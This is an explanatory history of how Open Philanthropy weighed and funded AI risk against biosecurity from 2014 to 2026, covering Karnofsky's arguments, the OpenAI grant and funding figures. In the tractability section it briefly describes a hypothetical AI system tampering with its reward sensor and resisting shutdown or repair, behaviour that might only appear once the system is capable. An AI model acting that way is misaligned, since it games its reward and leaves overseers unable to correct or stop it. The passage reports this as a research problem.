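# How Open Philanthropy divided funding among AI risk, biosecurity and other catastrophic risks

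## How the risks were ranked in 2014 and 2015

Open Philanthropy is a large American grantmaker that looks for the causes where a donor's money will do the most good. Most of its funding comes from the couple Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who run a foundation called Good Ventures. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Part of the couple's money goes to preventing disasters that could set back or end human civilisation, such as pandemics and accidents with advanced artificial intelligence. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

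Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that searches for well-evidenced charities serving the global poor. GiveWell and Good Ventures ran a joint project, GiveWell Labs, to investigate a much wider range of causes. In August 2014 Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, announced the project's new name in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*. The project was then only a brand with a website, and its staff still worked for GiveWell or Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy did not become an independent organisation until June 2017 (GiveWell 2017), so the 2014 and 2015 rankings appeared on GiveWell's blog.

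Open Philanthropy's staff investigate causes and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* explains that Good Ventures has no employees of its own and relies on those recommendations. Tuna chairs both of Open Philanthropy's governing boards, and Moskovitz sits on both. The couple makes the final decisions. For example, Good Ventures itself announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. By late 2025 the partnership had given away over $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Other donors gave a little over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in the first ten and a half months of 2025.

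### How to compare one cause with another

Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) defined a global catastrophic risk as one severe enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course. This includes human extinction, the end of industrial civilisation, and a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards.

The staff used three criteria to choose among causes. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little attention others give it; the 2014 and 2015 documents use the opposite term, crowdedness. Tractability is how much difference a funder's money can make. Catastrophic risks as a group score well on importance and neglectedness but poorly on tractability. Governments and insurers have little incentive to address them, because most of the benefit goes to future generations, who cannot vote or complain, and each person alive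 today gets only a small share of the rest. Tractability is low because nobody has practice at preventing such events, and a donor would struggle to know whether a grant had reduced the danger.

The criteria are substitutes for a calculation that is usually too hard to do directly. In *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (2024), Emily Oehlsen, a managing director at Open Philanthropy, set out the underlying rule that a funder should move money to the cause where another dollar would do more good, until the last dollar in each cause does the same good. Her example is a donor choosing between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa, which killed about 387,000 people under 20 in 2019, and childhood cancer in rich countries, which killed about 7,400. The donor starts with the cheapest ways of preventing malaria deaths and then funds more expensive ones. Once another dollar would save no more lives if spent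 on malaria than on cancer, the donor funds both, though malaria gets far more. The good done by the last dollar also sets the funding bar, and the organisation turns down grants that fall below it and saves the money.

Oehlsen was describing the organisation's work on global health, where researchers can count deaths and years of healthy life. They have no such counts for catastrophic risks. For goals such as lowering the chance of a bioterrorist catastrophe, Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less informative and relies more on qualitative comparison and ranking. The rule was also limited when staff were unsure how to compare two causes. Open Philanthropy wrote in December 2016 that in such cases they often gave substantially to each, up to the point where returns fell off sharply.

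A common assumption is that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of all the money spent there. If F is total funding from all donors and k represents how important and tractable the field is, the good done is then k × ln(F), and the next dollar adds k/F. Halving the funding doubles the good that the next dollar does. Under the rule of equal marginal returns, each cause's total funding should be proportional to its k, so a cause with three times the k should have three times the money.

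The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to expect this logarithmic pattern in *Areas of endeavour*. He supposes that a field contains many separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others, and that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones. Researchers solve the easy ones first. Each further batch of problems then yields about as much benefit as the batch before but takes roughly ten times the resources. The logarithmic rule is only a rough approximation. In one of his spreadsheet models, with 100 problems that researchers tackle all at once, doubling the resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of the next unit by a factor of about 1.4, whereas the rule predicts 2.

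*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Open Philanthropy as assuming logarithmic returns to its grantmaking "by default". The post adds that Open Philanthropy assumed returns diminish more slowly for GiveWell's charities, where doubling the funding lowers the value of the next dollar by about 23%.

Cotton-Barratt warned that the rule is least reliable at the very beginning and very end of a field, and research on the dangers of AI was near its beginning in 2014. Under the rule, the first dollar in an empty field is worth an infinite amount, but early money may achieve little if there are no researchers to hire and no agreed problems to work on.

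### The June 2014 ranking

GiveWell's plan for 2014 included a "stretch goal" of making substantial commitments to some catastrophic risks by the end of the year. By June the staff had published brief investigations of seven specific risks, each based on some reading and a few conversations with experts, and had studied biosecurity and geoengineering in more depth. Alexander Berger, who later became Open Philanthropy's chief executive, then published a provisional ranking in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*. He put biosecurity first, geoengineering research second and AI third, and wrote that he was not very confident in the ranking.

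He first set most natural risks aside. *Homo sapiens* has existed for several hundred thousand years. If the species had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving 30 such periods would have been 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%, so the natural risk is probably lower than 10% per 10,000 years. Atomic weapons and biotechnology are only decades old, so the species' long survival is not evidence about the risks they pose.

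Humanity's survival so far is little evidence against an extinction risk of 1% per 10,000 years, because at that rate the chance of surviving 30 such periods is about 74%. That risk is only about 0.01% per century, however, far below the 1% or more that Berger guessed each of his three leading candidates might carry over the next 50 to 100 years. The calculation has two other weaknesses. Berger acknowledged the first, which philosophers call anthropic bias. Only a species that has survived can look back on its record, so the record will look reassuring whatever the true odds were. The second is that the calculation covers only extinction, while the definition of a global catastrophic risk also includes collapses that some people would survive.

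Berger therefore checked the conclusion against particular hazards, and the asteroid figures are the most precise. In a 2010 report, the US National Research Council put the yearly chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at 1 in 100 million, and the chance of a smaller impact that might still cause a global catastrophe at 1 in 700,000, or about 1 in 7,000 per century. But NASA had already tracked 93% of the asteroids in the smaller class and found none on course to hit Earth in the next few centuries. The untracked 7% left a risk of roughly 1 in 100,000 per century.

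Berger thought volcanic eruptions large enough to cause major crop failures happen no more than once in 10,000 years, which still allows a chance of up to 1% per century, far above the asteroid figure. He marked volcanoes down on tractability because nobody can prevent an eruption and forecasts are poor. His sources disagreed widely about geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances from the sun that can damage power grids. One consultant warned of a "years-long global blackout", while in a separate model about a tenth of Americans lost power for between two weeks and two years.

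Among the human-made risks, Berger looked for those that could do extreme harm and received little philanthropic money. He passed over nuclear weapons because he considered the field more crowded than his three candidates.

Biosecurity covers pandemics, bioterrorism, biological weapons and biological research that could be used to cause harm. Berger ranked it first because it combined a credible present danger from natural pandemics, especially influenza, with a more speculative future danger from new biotechnology. The US government spent about $5 billion on the field in 2012. Berger knew of only one American foundation working on it, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, and its involvement was fairly low. The Sloan Foundation had previously run a programme.

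Whether a field like biosecurity is crowded depends on whether government money is counted. Berger's second choice, solar geoengineering, would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and his staff found only about $10 million a year in research funding for it worldwide. Under the logarithmic rule, with government money included, biosecurity's k would have to be about 500 times as large as geoengineering's for the next dollar to do as much good there. Berger did not make this calculation. He argued that government and philanthropic money might differ, because foundations work under different incentives and constraints, and a modest grant might influence how a government spends a far larger sum. The argument is plausible, but it was untested in 2014, and Berger admitted that he did not yet know what a donor should fund in biosecurity.

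Berger gave two reasons to work on geoengineering. If climate change turned out much worse than expected, geoengineering might offer a cheap and fast response, though a much worse one than cutting emissions. It might also be cheap enough for one small country to try alone, which could start a conflict, so somebody needed to work out how to govern it. The main objection was that research might weaken the will to cut emissions, which Berger thought relatively unlikely.

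### The disagreement over AI

Berger ranked AI third, but he was not sure it belonged above some of the risks he had left off the list, and he expected it to get less money than the other two. He thought that machines might come to outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks within decades, and that extremely powerful autonomous systems could conceivably cause a global catastrophe. However, most academic AI researchers did not seem to see much danger in that, and he was inclined to defer to them. He stayed interested because he had found no rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that justified their lack of concern. He thought paying for one could be worthwhile, even if it proved them right.

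Berger included in the post a dissent from Karnofsky, who rated AI as more promising "to a fairly substantial degree". Karnofsky accepted that expert opinion was a reason to doubt that preparation would help yet, but he thought the stakes justified the work even if it was unlikely to succeed. He wanted well-resourced, full-time efforts with real input from mainstream computer scientists, and as far as he could tell none existed. He guessed that the field was quiet because nobody had got round to acting, rather than out of "justified confidence that action is not needed now".

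Berger and Karnofsky interpreted the same facts differently. Berger treated the experts' lack of concern as evidence that the risk was small, while Karnofsky treated the lack of activity as a sign of neglect. The evidence they had in June 2014 could not settle the matter, since the field could have been nearly empty for either reason.

### The March 2015 update

Nine months later, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* revised the ranking. The staff had also dropped their plan to commit early to a small number of causes, at perhaps $5 million to $30 million a year each. They now kept a longer list of causes and waited for a strong opportunity in any of them. Within six months, they aimed to be close to one "big bet", meaning a grant of at least $5 million or a full-time hire.

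Biosecurity still ranked first, and hiring someone to lead the work was the staff's highest priority. They judged biosecurity the most threatening risk on their list, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence", and were fairly convinced that money could improve the world's preparedness. The work also suited a specialist. It ranges from local health departments to international bodies, and some measures help against both natural and engineered outbreaks, so a newcomer could easily pursue the short-run benefits and lose sight of the long-run goal. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa was drawing attention to the field, but the staff did not expect other funders to take up most of the good opportunities soon.

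They placed AI, geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and projects that cut across several risks, such as food security, in the second tier. Geomagnetic storms had moved up from Berger's list of lesser natural hazards because conflicting claims about them were still unresolved. The consultant David Roodman was investigating them.

The staff had received important news about AI during the nine months. They had begun asking computer scientists for their views on arguments like those in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines more capable than people. They paused when they learned that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, was planning a conference on the subject, and they sent two people to attend. An open letter followed, and the staff thought it made fairly clear that a wide variety of experts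 saw real risks in AI and useful research to do now. This removed much of Berger's reason for holding back. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to fund such research.

Musk's $10 million made the cause more credible and more crowded. A year earlier, Open Philanthropy had estimated the annual budget of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the few groups working on the problem, at about $1.1 million. By comparison, Musk's donation was large enough that it could cover the obvious grants for some time, or it could attract new researchers who would need more funding later. GiveWell could not tell which would happen, and planned to follow what the Future of Life Institute funded and what gaps remained.

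The staff said they did not rank AI first because they were unsure what Musk's gift would leave unfunded and because the field was too small to keep a full-time grantmaker busy. Neither reason was a judgement that the danger was small.

A third obstacle was the breadth of the definition. In August 2015 Nick Beckstead, who also worked on catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, argued in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* that disasters killing hundreds of millions of people deserve about as much concern as extinction, because they are much more likely and civilisation might never fully recover from one. On that view, the value of biosecurity includes preventing terrible pandemics that most people would survive. Someone who counted only extinction would rank AI higher, because a hostile and very capable machine might hunt down survivors, which a virus could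 not do. Beckstead conceded that his argument was most open to dispute in the case of AI and put off that discussion.

The last obstacle was the weight given to each criterion. The case for AI rested on its importance, while its weaknesses in 2015 mostly concerned tractability. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that over the past decade the organisation has come to give significantly more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability. Karnofsky had leaned that way in his 2014 note, but nobody at Open Philanthropy had yet published a full argument that the stakes in AI were high enough and near enough in time to outweigh the shortage of people to fund.

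## Karnofsky's 2016 case for putting AI first

Karnofsky published a full argument in two blog posts in May 2016. In the first, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he described the kind of AI that concerned him and estimated how soon it might arrive. In the second, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that the cause scored very well on importance and neglectedness and reasonably well on tractability, and that Open Philanthropy should therefore make it a major priority that year.

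Karnofsky called this a larger "bet" than the organisation was placing on its other focus areas, but it mainly committed senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He was not sure they would find any very large grants to make in 2016. He promised a formal review after about a year.

### Importance

Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, which AI meets if it satisfies any one of these conditions:

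- It could do all the work of human scientists, without help, in developing a technology that causes such a change.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what a person would cost.
- It is itself the technology that causes the change, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

A system could count as transformative AI while lacking many human abilities, for instance by speeding up one important science. The term is therefore broader than "superintelligence", and having more routes to transformative AI makes it more likely that one of them succeeds soon.

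Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years "with moderate robustness", and at least a 1% chance "with high robustness". He used "robustness" to mean his confidence that the most thorough investigation possible would produce an estimate at least that high.

Surveys of experts supported the forecast, but Karnofsky gave them little weight. In the one he thought most useful, leading AI researchers estimated when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could carry out most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He suspected most of the answers were off the cuff.

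He relied more on long discussions with three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They and three other researchers listed the kinds of reasoning that people could do but AI could not. The list did not look especially long, and many of the problems on it seemed likely to be solved by deep learning, in which large neural networks learn patterns from data. Deep learning had already helped cut the best error rate in an image-recognition contest from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Karnofsky thought one to three more breakthroughs of that size might be enough. The group's own guesses suggested a chance of at least 10%.

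Outsiders could not check most of this. Karnofsky admitted that his view depended on many undocumented conversations, and he did not expect the post to convince a sceptical reader.

He expected AI to do more good than harm overall, and he did not think the AI systems of 2016 posed catastrophic risks. He thought transformative AI could cause a global catastrophe in two ways. The first was misuse, in which a government, terrorist group or other power-seeker uses AI to develop an enormously powerful technology. The second was an accident, in which a very capable system pursues a goal that its designers specified badly. He thought catastrophic accidents were not very likely because he expected people to take precautions, but he had met "very large differences of opinion" about this. He gave less priority to job losses from automation, which would probably come gradually and do less extreme damage.

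### Neglectedness

Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier investigation with the same title as Karnofsky's post, found that the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, was about as small as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By 2016, Musk was concentrating on OpenAI, then a new nonprofit AI laboratory. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

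He was also concerned that few people at the safety organisations had much experience of mainstream AI research, and that mainstream researchers had little incentive to study the risks. He wanted leading researchers to take charge of this research, and institutions with policy expertise to work out how governments and companies should respond to different scenarios.

OpenAI makes it harder to assess the claim that AI risk was neglected. Its funders had committed $1 billion, and Karnofsky listed reducing risks as one of its aims. Even a tenth of that money, if it went to safety research, would be far more than the two institutes spent. Karnofsky accepted that the AI laboratories might end up covering everything Open Philanthropy planned to fund.

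### Tractability

Tractability had long been Karnofsky's main doubt. He used to think AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that any technical work done at the time would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because of the 20-year forecast, since methods would have less time to change if the technology came soon. He had also learned of specific technical problems that researchers could already study.

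His main example came from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The company DeepMind built one such system that learned to play Atari games, with the game score as its reward. Within the game, it could get a high score only by playing well. A more capable system acting in the real world might instead tamper with the sensor that reports its reward so that it always shows the maximum. The system would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or repairing the sensor.

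Such a system would be doing what its designers had specified, so better learning would not solve the problem. Testing might also miss the behaviour, because it might appear only once the system was sophisticated enough and knew enough about the world to discover it. The research task is to design a system that pursues a real goal in the world and treats the reward only as imperfect evidence of how well it is doing.

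Karnofsky thought that work on such problems could be useful even if the solutions were never used in a transformative system. It would give researchers something concrete to work on, which would help build a community of people who could deal with the risks later. He thought foundations were good at this kind of patient support. In a later interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said the field had since moved from frustrating conceptual work to practical engineering, where researchers can tell whether they have solved a problem. His account supports his 2016 view that the field could become tractable, but it does not show how much the early grants contributed.

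### Putting the premises together

Karnofsky used what he called "an expected-value framework", which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. He did not publish a calculation, so the numbers here are invented to show how the reasoning works.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, a 5% chance that it would then kill everyone, and a grant programme that would prevent one in every thousand of those catastrophes. The programme lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in a million. With 7 billion people alive, that saves 35,000 lives on average, even without counting future generations, so the programme beats one that is certain to save 10,000 lives.

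If the chance of transformative AI is only 1%, the figure drops to 3,500 lives and the other programme does better. A tenfold cut in either of the other two numbers has the same effect, so the case is only as strong as its least supported number. Karnofsky had investigated the first number at length, had a rough impression of the second, and offered no estimate of the third, the share of the risk that grants could remove. That share could even be negative, since he thought it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good" in this field.

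The forecast still matters more than the multiplication suggests, because Karnofsky also used it to argue that the problem was tractable. If transformative AI is a century away, research done today is less likely to be useful. He wrote that without the forecast, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

### What Karnofsky compared AI with

Karnofsky wrote that he could think of nothing else as likely as AI to be so transformative on a similar timescale, with such a large gap between the best and worst outcomes. He judged the stakes to be so much higher than those of Open Philanthropy's work on US policy that they more than made up for the low probability. But he gave no figures for pandemics or nuclear war. In a footnote to the main post, he conceded that a few other causes were as important, though none was more so.

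A short section of the background post lists other developments that might deserve similar attention: advances in biology, cheap clean energy, new manufacturing methods, social science, pandemics, extreme climate change, and large shifts in geopolitics or culture. The list does not include nuclear war. Karnofsky thought that most of these developments were not much more likely than transformative AI over the next 20 years, with pandemics as "the major exception". He favored AI because the field was moving fast, nobody could name a clear obstacle to further progress, and progress in AI could speed up many of the other developments.

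These are good reasons to take AI seriously, but they do not show that it should rank above biosecurity. In the invented example, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.5%. If the chance of an equally deadly pandemic were 1%, a programme that cut that risk by a thousandth would save 70,000 lives on average, twice as many as the AI programme. The 2016 posts do not contain the estimates needed for a real comparison, which are the size of each risk and how much grants could reduce it. Those missing estimates mattered less for a one-year decision about staff time than they would have for a permanent division of money.

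### What AI researchers thought

Before publishing the main post, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers outside its usual circle to discuss the plan, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 agreed. About three-quarters of the conversations were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were with students and junior researchers. Karnofsky reported that most people seemed broadly supportive and that there were fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. The conversations made him slightly more confident in the plan.

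The conversations are weak evidence that the plan was right. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks, and many of the conversations were short. A few prominent people who Karnofsky suspected were very sceptical declined to talk, so the 25 who did probably leaned towards agreement. They may also have been polite to an organisation that was about to fund research in their field. The conversations do show that the staff had not missed a widely known, decisive objection.

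In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published in September 2016, Karnofsky wrote that he first heard the case for AI risk in 2007, from people who admired MIRI. Almost no recognised experts endorsed it, and he assumed they had strong counterarguments that they were not bothering to state. By 2012 he thought he had found the main one. MIRI assumed that advanced AI would be an "agent" that acts on its own to reach goals, but he thought people could build a "tool" that only analyses information and gives advice.

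In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues had no particular arguments against the risks, but were uninterested in them or afraid of looking unserious. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* got a great deal of favourable attention when it came out in 2014, though he had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his tool argument, and the growth of reinforcement learning suggested to him that agents might be easier to build than tools. The 2015 conference on AI risk convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

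Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had real expertise in the subject, so he could infer little from experts' silence. He and Berger had disagreed in 2014 about how to interpret that silence. The new evidence favours Karnofsky's interpretation, but it does not show that the danger is large, since experts can lack a rebuttal simply because they have never looked for one.

### Objections and replies

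Karnofsky took most care to answer the objection that he was falling for Pascal's mugging, an argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else. He had criticised that kind of argument himself. He replied that 10% is not tiny, and that his investigation could have produced a lower figure. For example, he would have lowered it if his advisers had found a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems. By comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

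This is a good defence of the forecast, but not of the rest of the calculation. In the invented example, the programme has only a 1 in 200,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A chance that small can still be worth funding if some evidence supports each number used to estimate it, but the evidence was weakest on what grants could achieve.

He also worried about being in an "echo chamber", since his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing one another's views. He therefore sought out sceptics, but he argued that it would be a mistake to ignore well-informed people because they were friends. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, reported that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei had once been roommates and that Karnofsky later married Amodei's sister Daniela. Such ties don't make the advisers wrong, but they make the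 advisers' agreement weaker evidence than agreement among six strangers would be.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky accepted that some forms of advanced AI might be hundreds of years away, but he had found no systematic argument for that view and preferred surveys to short public statements. He thought the surveys were off the cuff too, however, which weakens his reply.

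In their earlier investigation, the staff had raised a different difficulty, which was that people could lose control of an AI system only if it had very broad abilities and acted as an agent. Narrower AI might change the world so much before such a system existed that the risks would look completely different. Karnofsky's broad definition of transformative AI partly deals with this because it can include narrower systems, but much of the technical research he wanted to fund was about agents.

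Karnofsky listed several more reservations of his own:

- **The work might be futile.** The technology was distant and poorly understood. He replied that foundations are well placed to make long-term bets that will probably fail, and that training more people would be useful even if the first research projects were not.
- **Publicity might lead to premature regulation.** He thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably do harm, by slowing down useful technology or driving research abroad. He planned to talk about the benefits of AI as well as the risks, and was willing to fund analysts who might argue against regulation.
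- **Accidents might prove easy to prevent.** Early safety research would then look like a waste. He replied that finding this out would still be useful, because people could turn their attention to misuse.

Open Philanthropy later examined the premises in more detail, building a team from 2019 to investigate the beliefs behind its choice of causes. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalled an early summary of the hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team produced long public reports on when transformative AI might arrive and how it might go wrong. These reports gave outsiders much more to check than the 2016 posts had, but they came after the organisation had made AI a priority.

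### The forecast in 2026, and Karnofsky's later career

The 20 years end in May 2036, and a little over half of them have passed. AI has not yet caused a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. No system can do most of the jobs people held in 2016, many of which involve physical work. AI looks much closer than it did in 2016 to doing scientific research unaided, which is the first condition in Karnofsky's detailed definition.

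Some of the people Karnofsky drew on in 2016 now think the danger is near. Amodei, who co-founded and runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". Paul Christiano, whose research ideas Karnofsky had listed as promising, now works at Anthropic. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Both men belong to the circle that Karnofsky worried might be an echo chamber, but leading AI researchers also backed Christiano's warning.

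A forecast of "at least 10%" is hard to prove wrong, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Still, anyone making the forecast today would probably choose a much higher number, and Ng's "hundreds of years" looks badly mistaken. Karnofsky's premise about timing has held up well, but that is little evidence of whether grants could reduce the risk.

Karnofsky moved from funding the field to working in it. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. In 2023 he took leave as Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive and then became its director of AI strategy, according to the Wikipedia article *Holden Karnofsky*. He left in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president.

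At Anthropic, Karnofsky works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing its models' risks. He led the development of the third version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and defended it in February 2026 in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The new version dropped several earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that less careful companies might take the lead if it slowed down alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the change a breach of trust. In 2016, Karnofsky had warned that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might not take enough precautions.

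## How the money was split between AI and biosecurity, 2016 to 2026

Biosecurity came first in the 2014 and 2015 rankings, but AI has since received most of the money. In both 2024 and 2025 the organisation committed more than five times as much to AI as to biosecurity, according to Coefficient Giving's post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from about September 2026.

| Year | AI | Biosecurity | AI's share of the two |
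|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 85% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 84% |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million by about September | roughly 83–87% |

The 2026 share is an estimate that assumes AI funding reaches $1 billion and biosecurity funding ends the year between $150 million and $200 million. Total funding for the two causes more than doubled in 2025 and will probably more than double again in 2026, but the split between them has hardly changed.

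Coefficient Giving said the AI figures cover technical safety research, security and field-building (recruiting and training people to work on AI risk). It did not mention policy work. If it counts policy grants elsewhere, AI's true share is higher.

### Why other counts differ

Technical safety research is only part of the AI total. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger put funding for this research at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Counting only this research as AI funding would make AI's share of the combined AI and biosecurity total 61% in 2024 and 71% in 2025.

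Counts based on the public grants database are also lower. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* found $63.6 million of AI safety grants in 2024, well under half of the organisation's own figure. It used a narrower definition, and the database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, as Berger (2025) explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. Grants can also take a long time to appear. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* thought the database might be missing as much as half of the 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

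The organisation's figures are also for commitments, which grantees may spend over several years. In 2026 it renewed its support for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. The whole sum counts towards 2026, though it averages less than $23 million a year.

### The early years and the OpenAI grant

The split was much more even in 2019, when donors across the effective altruism movement gave about $41 million to biosecurity and $40 million to AI. Open Philanthropy was the largest of these donors.

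*Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* covers 107 grants and finds that the yearly total rose by about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021, after adjusting for inflation. However, the totals varied so much from year to year that the trend could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

A single grant could dominate a year's funding. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI. In October, it recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. AI safety grants since 2017 total about $336 million, or 12% of Open Philanthropy's giving across all causes, according to the database count in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Without the OpenAI grant, the total is $306 million and the share is 11%.

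OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership.

The staff gave several reasons for the size of the OpenAI grant. They thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to influence the outcome far more than groups that worked only on safety. They also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, and expected a close relationship with a leading laboratory to help them respond to events. OpenAI had other funders, so even a large grant would not make it dependent on one donor.

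The grant page also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties matter because the staff relied heavily on their technical advisers when they judged OpenAI to be one of the two most important laboratories, though that judgement has held up well. Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures in August 2017.

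Critics later argued that the grant had helped create a company that made AI more dangerous. In the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant, who had reviewed messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky, saw an "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant. More likely, OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and set up its for-profit arm before 2019, or its other early funders would have given more. Another participant asked whether OpenAI would have achieved enough before its money ran out to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion.

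The first reply is convincing on its limited point, since OpenAI was founded in 2015 and already had large pledges from other donors. But by Open Philanthropy's own reasoning, the grant was worth making only if the partnership made OpenAI more careful, and outsiders have little evidence about whether it did.

### The 2022 losses and the higher bar

Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. During 2022 its available assets fell by about half, largely because Moskovitz still held a lot of Meta stock, which lost value that year. By March 2024 the assets had recovered about half of that loss, according to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024).

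In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set up the FTX Future Fund that February to pay for work on AI, pandemics and other long-term problems. The fund gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety in about six months, and Open Philanthropy had expected it to eventually give tens of billions of dollars to catastrophic risks. Many of its grantees had planned around money that never arrived or that they had to return.

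Karnofsky paused most new commitments to AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community while the staff decided how much to raise the funding bar. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes how they decided. "Longtermist" was then the organisation's label for its catastrophic-risk work.

The head of each team ranked the team's grants from the previous 18 months. Karnofsky merged the lists into one ranking, mostly deferring to the team heads, and divided it into tiers. He then estimated how much the organisation could spend each year if it wanted its money for this work to last 20 to 50 years. With a 5% return after inflation, spending about 8% of the starting capital each year would use it up in 20 years, and 5.5% would use it up in 50.

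He decided to fund every grant in the top four tiers, but to fund those in the fifth only under certain conditions, such as when they took little time to investigate. About 40% of the previous 18 months' spending would have passed the stricter test, and about 70% would have passed the looser one. His best guess was that 55% would have qualified. The staff had also tried to set the bar by calculating how much each grant reduced the risk of catastrophe, but he did not trust the results enough to act on them.

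This exercise is the closest thing to a direct comparison of AI and biosecurity grants that Open Philanthropy has described in public. It put both on a single scale, so it could have shown which cause offered better value at the margin, but Karnofsky published only the combined percentages. Some readers asked for the full list, and others warned that people would treat the tiers as verdicts on whole organisations.

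The higher bar for grants also affected Wytham Abbey, a large house near Oxford that Open Philanthropy had helped to buy as a venue for events. Berger wrote that FTX's promises had made money look plentiful and lowered the bar, and that the purchase would not have passed the new one. Open Philanthropy asked the charity that owned the house to sell it. Berger regretted not objecting to the purchase at the time, because critics came to see the "effective altruist castle" as a symbol of hypocrisy.

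### The 2023 review

At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff began a review to advise Tuna and Moskovitz on how to divide money between global health and catastrophic risks. They concluded that extra money should go to catastrophic risks if they could find good enough grants. They aimed to roughly double that spending over the following few years while keeping the higher standard for grants.

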